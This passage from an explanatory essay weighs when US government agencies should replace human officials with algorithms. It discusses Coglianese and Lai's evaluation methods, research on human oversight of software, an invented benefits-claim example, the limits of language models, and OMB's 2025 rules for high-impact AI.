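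All this is US law. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* recounts how a Dutch court halted SyRI on human rights grounds in 2020. SyRI combined data from public bodies to identify likely benefit and tax fraudsters. Even in the United States, a system's legality does not settle Calo and Citron's question of whether an agency that cannot understand its own decisions should keep its authority to make them.

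### One mistake, repeated

Solove and Matsumi argue that a biased algorithm can do more harm than biased officials because it applies the same bias to everyone. They say human inconsistency can soften the effect of bias.

Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, more or less at random, while a single system wrongly refuses only 8%, all from people with one rare illness. If everyone who was refused applies again, a different official will approve most of the people the first one wrongly refused, leaving about 1% of valid claims refused twice. The system will refuse the same 8% again. The average error rate doesn't show this difference, or that one group bears all of the system's errors.

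The example assumes that officials' mistakes are independent, which makes the officials look better than they are. If most of them share a prejudice, a second application will face the same prejudice. The big differences between disability judges in Dallas suggest that much human error varies from one official to the next, but certainly not all of it.

Coglianese and Lai argue that a shared fault may be easier to repair. It should also be easier to notice when it affects thousands of people in the same way. But it may still go unrepaired. MiDAS ran for nearly two years with its 93% error rate, and Calo and Citron reported in 2021 that New York was still using the algorithm from the Arkansas case.

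The law may be partly to blame. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that the *Mathews* test is poorly suited to this kind of error, because finding out why a program went wrong has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many cases. A $500,000 investigation looks like a waste of money when the claimant in court stands to gain $5,000, but it is worth the cost if the same fault has affected a thousand people. An agency that compares software with its staff therefore needs to know who suffers from the errors and how quickly it could find them, as well as how many there are.

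### More than two options

In their abstract, Coglianese and Lai ask which will work better, "human algorithms or digital ones". Most systems in use combine the two. Coglianese and Lai recognise this in *Assessing Automated Administration*, where they distinguish software that advises a person, software that sets a default a person can override, and software that decides.

Keeping a person involved may not be much of a safeguard. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, concludes from the research that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that policies require. They defer to the software, overlook its errors, and often make the result less accurate when they overrule it. Green adds that having a human reviewer can make a faulty tool look acceptable.

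In *Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin court required warnings about the limitations of COMPAS. When Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača gave the same warnings to participants in an experiment, the warnings had "no significant effect" on the participants' decisions.

Other evidence is less gloomy. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. People may therefore trust advice too much whatever its source, in which case replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

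Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. This fits well with Coglianese and Lai's method. If a judge will see the software's score, the agency should test how the judge decides with it, as the researchers did in the Dane County bail trial, because the agency can learn little from the software's accuracy alone about how the two will perform together.

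An agency could also keep its officials and improve the way they work. In the Penn summary, *ALGORITHM vs. ALGORITHM*, Coglianese and Lai accept that training can counteract some biases but note that it cannot always remove them. In the companion paper, they write that training and overseeing people can be costly, ineffective or both.

Training is only one possible reform. A benefits agency could simplify its forms, audit a sample of each judge's decisions, or have more than one judge hear the difficult claims. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right 78.4% of the time. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, and three judges cost more than one. But an agency could try such panels on a few hundred borderline claims before it spent anything on software.

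Coglianese and Lai's comparison is somewhat lopsided. They recommend digital algorithms only if agencies use them "with care", which means planning, testing and money, but they compare them with a human process that has had no such attention. The status quo is the right baseline for deciding whether a new system would be an improvement. To decide whether it is the best use of the budget, an agency would have to compare it with spending the same money on the officials it already has.

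## How should an agency decide whether to automate?

An agency choosing between staff and software has to weigh speed, money, errors and fairness, which have no common unit. In the 2020 report, Coglianese compares three ways to do this and recommends one. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* presents the same three and makes the same recommendation.

### Three ways to weigh the options

Courts apply *Mathews balancing* in due process cases, but an agency could also use it to choose between two systems. The Supreme Court described the test in words. As a formula, the value of a system is:

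V = (P × A) − C

P is what each person has at stake, A is the number of correct decisions, and C is the cost to the government. The agency should switch from officials to software if:

P × (A of software − A of officials) > C of software − C of officials

Switching does not change what a benefit is worth to the claimant, so P is the same for both systems. If the software is more accurate and also cheaper, the left side is positive and the right side negative, so the software is the better choice under the test, whatever the value of P. Coglianese told the Harvard audience that the test is "like made for machine learning algorithms". He considers this a reason for agencies not to rely on the test, because it leaves out other things that matter, such as effects on the rest of society.

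In *benefit-cost analysis*, an agency converts every consequence into money and picks the option with the highest net benefit. The method is complete in principle, but agencies rarely have the data, and some consequences are hard to price. Coglianese gives the example of a system that is more accurate and efficient overall but makes more errors against a racial group that has historically faced discrimination. He doubts that anyone can justify putting the gain and the loss in the same units.

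*Multicriteria analysis* keeps each criterion in its own units. The agency lists its criteria, rates both options on each one (for example, with a plus, a plus/minus or a minus), and looks at all the ratings together before it decides. Coglianese prefers this method because it covers more than *Mathews* balancing and requires less precision than benefit-cost analysis.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the method matters. Suppose 10,000 people a year have a valid claim to a benefit worth $8,000. Of these, 9,000 have had steady jobs and 1,000 have done seasonal work, which leaves incomplete records.

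| | Officials | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Steady workers wrongly refused | 900 (10%) | 450 (5%) |
| Seasonal workers wrongly refused | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| Total wrongly refused | 1,000 | 750 |
| Yearly cost | $4 million | $3 million |

The software easily passes *Mathews* balancing. It makes 250 more correct decisions, worth $2 million to claimants, and saves the government $1 million. But it also makes a seasonal worker three times as likely to lose a benefit she is owed.

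The software also comes out ahead in a simple benefit-cost analysis, which counts each wrongful refusal as an $8,000 loss, whoever suffers it. The agency could give extra weight to the seasonal workers' losses. Steady workers gain $3.6 million, the government gains $1 million and seasonal workers lose $1.6 million, so the software would fail the analysis only if each dollar lost by a seasonal worker counted for more than about $2.90 gained by anyone else. Someone has to choose that weight, and readers can't tell from the final total what it was.

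Multicriteria analysis keeps the seasonal workers in their own row of the table. Coglianese leaves the weight of each row to the agency, so two agencies could fill in the same table and reach opposite decisions. Pluses and minuses are also too coarse, because error rates of 11% and 30% might both get a minus. Coglianese tells agencies to ask how much better or worse each option is, which is a good reason to put the actual figures in the table.

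An agency can also use the separate rows to find a better option. If the software decided the steady workers' claims and officials decided the rest, wrongful refusals would fall to 550 and neither group would be worse off than before. This would cost more than using the software for everyone, and it would work only if the agency could tell the two groups apart in advance.

### What a task must offer

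Before an agency compares error rates, it has to check that machine learning can do the task. *Assessing Automated Administration*, by Coglianese and Lai, lists four preconditions. One is that the agency has the money, expertise and computing power it needs, and the other three concern the task itself. Coglianese illustrates one of those three, the need for data, by contrasting asylum claims with claims for black lung benefits, which go to coal miners with lung disease caused by dust. The same contrast can illustrate the other two.

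Machine learning requires a precise goal, such as predicting whether a chest X-ray shows a disease. The standard for asylum is less precise. An applicant must have a "well-founded fear of future persecution", which US courts take to mean a fear that is both genuine and objectively reasonable. Officials can apply that standard without agreeing on exactly how much danger makes a fear reasonable. Coglianese uses Sunstein's term for such compromises, "incompletely theorized agreements", and notes that people have to settle what these agreements leave open in order to use machine learning.

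A precise goal can still be the wrong one. US regulators once set a standard for medicine packaging that measured how well it kept children out. Many adults also struggled to open the packages, so they left them open afterwards, and the regulators had to redefine the goal. A fairness goal is even harder to set. In the invented example, the agency could aim to give seasonal workers a share of awards that matches their share of applicants, or to wrongly refuse them no more often than anyone else. The law may not specify which of these goals to choose or how much accuracy to give up for it.

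**The agency needs enough data on similar cases.** Software can learn from thousands of X-rays because they are similar enough, but asylum applicants may have fled for reasons that appear in no other file. Even when an agency has handled many similar cases, its records may be on paper or in databases that don't share an identifier for each person or company.

**The data should still match the world.** A diseased lung looks much the same from one year to the next, but a coup can make a safe country dangerous within days. Coglianese's own example is an economic forecasting model used during a recession caused by a pandemic. He adds that human judgment also suffers in unprecedented times, so the agency should ask whether people or the algorithm would cope better.

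Black lung claims are a little less clear-cut than the contrast suggests, because a miner also has to show that the disease is totally disabling, and an X-ray does not establish that. An agency may therefore do better to divide a decision into parts and automate only the parts that meet the preconditions.

### Whether language models change the preconditions

Coglianese's 2020 report is about "narrow" AI, which does one well-defined task. A large language model, the kind of software behind today's chatbots, is much less restricted. An official can give it an asylum file and ask whether the applicant's fear is well-founded, and it will answer even though nobody has defined "well-founded" mathematically or collected thousands of similar cases. The company that built the model chose a mathematical goal for its training, but that goal had nothing to do with asylum law.

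An agency therefore no longer needs a precise goal to get answers from a model, but it still needs one to judge whether those answers are good. If experienced officials disagree about which fears are well-founded, the agency has no agreed answers against which to score the model. It could measure how often the model agrees with a panel of officials, but a high score would show only that the model decides as they do, and their inconsistency may be why the agency wanted software. Similarly, the agency can do without thousands of cases for training, but it still needs a good number for testing.

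Language models also weaken Coglianese and Lai's legal argument that delegating decisions to software is easier to justify because software needs an exact goal. A language model will run on an instruction as vague as "act in the public interest".

Most official uses are more modest. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists the common ones as answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarising meetings, and revising text. A person can still make the decision in each of these cases. But an official who reads a summary instead of a 200-page file will probably miss whatever the model left out, so an agency should test summaries for omissions before officials rely on them.

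### Testing the software against the staff

If a task meets the preconditions, the agency has to find out whether the software would improve on the existing process. Coglianese names three kinds of outcome to test.

*Goal performance* covers how well the system does the agency's job, including its accuracy, speed, cost and consistency.

*Effects on the people directly affected* include whether some of them suffer more of the errors and whether they feel well served. A chatbot with obvious flaws may still be better than hours on hold. Coglianese mentions eBay, whose software resolves most disputes without human help. Customers who have had a dispute are more likely to return than those who never had one. The example shows that people can accept an automated decision, but it is weak evidence about government, where far more may be at stake than a purchase and a dissatisfied claimant cannot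 go elsewhere.

*Effects on the wider public* depend on what happens after a mistake. A misdirected letter inconveniences two people, but licensing an unqualified pilot endangers everyone on the plane. The Postal Service might reasonably accept a few more sorting errors in return for a large saving, but a regulator looking for safety risks on offshore oil rigs should not accept more errors to save money.

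Developers test a model on past cases while they build it. Coglianese suggests that the agency then run it alongside its officials for a while, so that both decide the same new cases. The officials should not see the software's answers during the trial, because the agency needs to measure what they would decide alone. The agency also needs a way to establish which was right when the two disagree, such as the expert panels that the Bureau of Labor Statistics used for injury codes.

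Coglianese acknowledged in the Harvard talk that once an agency has replaced its staff, it may no longer be able to compare the software with human decision-makers, because their expertise goes with them. The report therefore advises another evaluation soon after launch, before the loss is irreversible. After that, the agency can compare each new version with the one before. This test is limited because old figures on human performance go out of date as the cases change, and nobody will know how officials would have handled the new ones. An agency could avoid this problem by keeping a small team to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answers. The agency should count the team's yearly cost when it works out what automation would save.

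### Lawsuits and public acceptance

The 2020 report also asks how likely the system is to get the agency sued or criticised. Coglianese puts the answer in a grid. One side is the stakes, and the other is whether the software provides an input, a default or the decision itself. His examples fill four of the six cells:

| | Input | Default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | | Reading addresses on mail | Resetting staff passwords |
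| High stakes | Risk scores for a sentencing judge | | Granting commercial pilots' licences |

The risk is lowest at the top left and highest at the bottom right. Coglianese does not conclude that agencies should avoid the bottom right, because high stakes can be a reason to use the more accurate system.

The grid measures risk to the agency, which can differ greatly from risk to the public. Poor claimants may lose a benefit and never sue, so a harmful system may look safe to the agency. Coglianese told the Harvard audience that agencies sometimes give too much weight to risks to themselves. According to the Penn summary, he and Lai reduce the main criteria to two in the Duke article: whether the preconditions are met and whether automation would improve outcomes. This is better than the grid, because an agency's fear of a lawsuit should influence how it prepares a system more than whether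 it adopts one that would serve the public better.

Public resistance is still a risk. Boston met a backlash when it used an algorithm to redesign its school bus schedules. Some resistance may come from algorithm aversion. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also describe "softer" forms of this aversion, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about which performs better. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agency that has not tested its system has given people no reason to trust it.

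Recent findings suggest that aversion to algorithms is far from universal. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary results in which people divided about equally when choosing between a person and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. If these findings hold up, an agency that publishes its test results can expect to win over some of its critics. Coglianese and Lai recommend publishing test results in any case, and also suggest outside peer review or an independent audit.

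Coglianese and Lai also give advice on planning, public participation and procurement. An agency should work through the criteria before it commits, and check whether it has the expertise to run the system. It should consult the public where the design involves choices about values, such as how to balance accuracy against equal error rates. Consultation is most useful early, while the agency can still change the goal.

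Procurement matters because agencies often buy their software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped build 72% of the deployed federal AI systems for which agencies described the development. In several court cases, contractors have claimed that their algorithms are trade secrets, which left agencies less able to explain decisions to the people who challenged them. Coglianese calls this "easily fixable" if the contract provides for disclosure, but the agency has to think of that before it signs and have enough bargaining power to insist. Coglianese and Lai also warn officials to treat sales pitches with care, since the public will blame the agency when a system fails.

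### What federal agencies have to do

The ACUS statement of December 2020 drew on Coglianese's report but did not adopt his method. Two ACUS staff members, Mark Thomson and John Cooney, describe the statement in The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies* (2021). The ten-page statement covers nine topics, including bias, privacy, security, how agencies buy AI systems and how much authority they give them. It includes no test for when an agency has handed too much to software and no guidance on how to balance the risks against efficiency. Thomson and Cooney explain that advice about particular tools would soon have gone out of date. That is a sensible reason to leave out technical details, but it makes sense to compare any tool with the existing process.

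The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies on the president's behalf, now requires such a comparison for some systems. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that sets out the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Someone at the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

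This is close to Coglianese and Lai's test but easier to pass. The agency can support the comparison with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it does not have to measure how often its officials are wrong. OMB also does not specify how large the benefit must be. In the invented example, the agency could probably meet the comparison requirement by reporting the saving and the drop in total refusals. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions, which makes it easier to run the side-by-side trials that Coglianese recommends.

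Whether an AI use falls into the stricter category depends largely on what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of that category, including tools that sort threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for federal hiring decisions, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category. But if a manager reads only the twenty applications that software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected everyone else.

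OMB also presumes that machine translation is high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. Summaries are not on its list, although a bad summary of a claimant's file can mislead an official as badly as a bad translation. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still apply the stricter rules to summaries.

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings, which starts from a higher figure for 2024, puts the increase at 69%. It counts 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, and found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk management. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and missing information does not prove that an agency skipped the comparison, but outsiders often cannot check without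 it. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that several parts of the Justice Department had not finished their assessments and said the work was in progress.

Many agencies still have time to measure how well their current process works before they change it. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a stage of development listed in the inventories were still pilots or not yet deployed.
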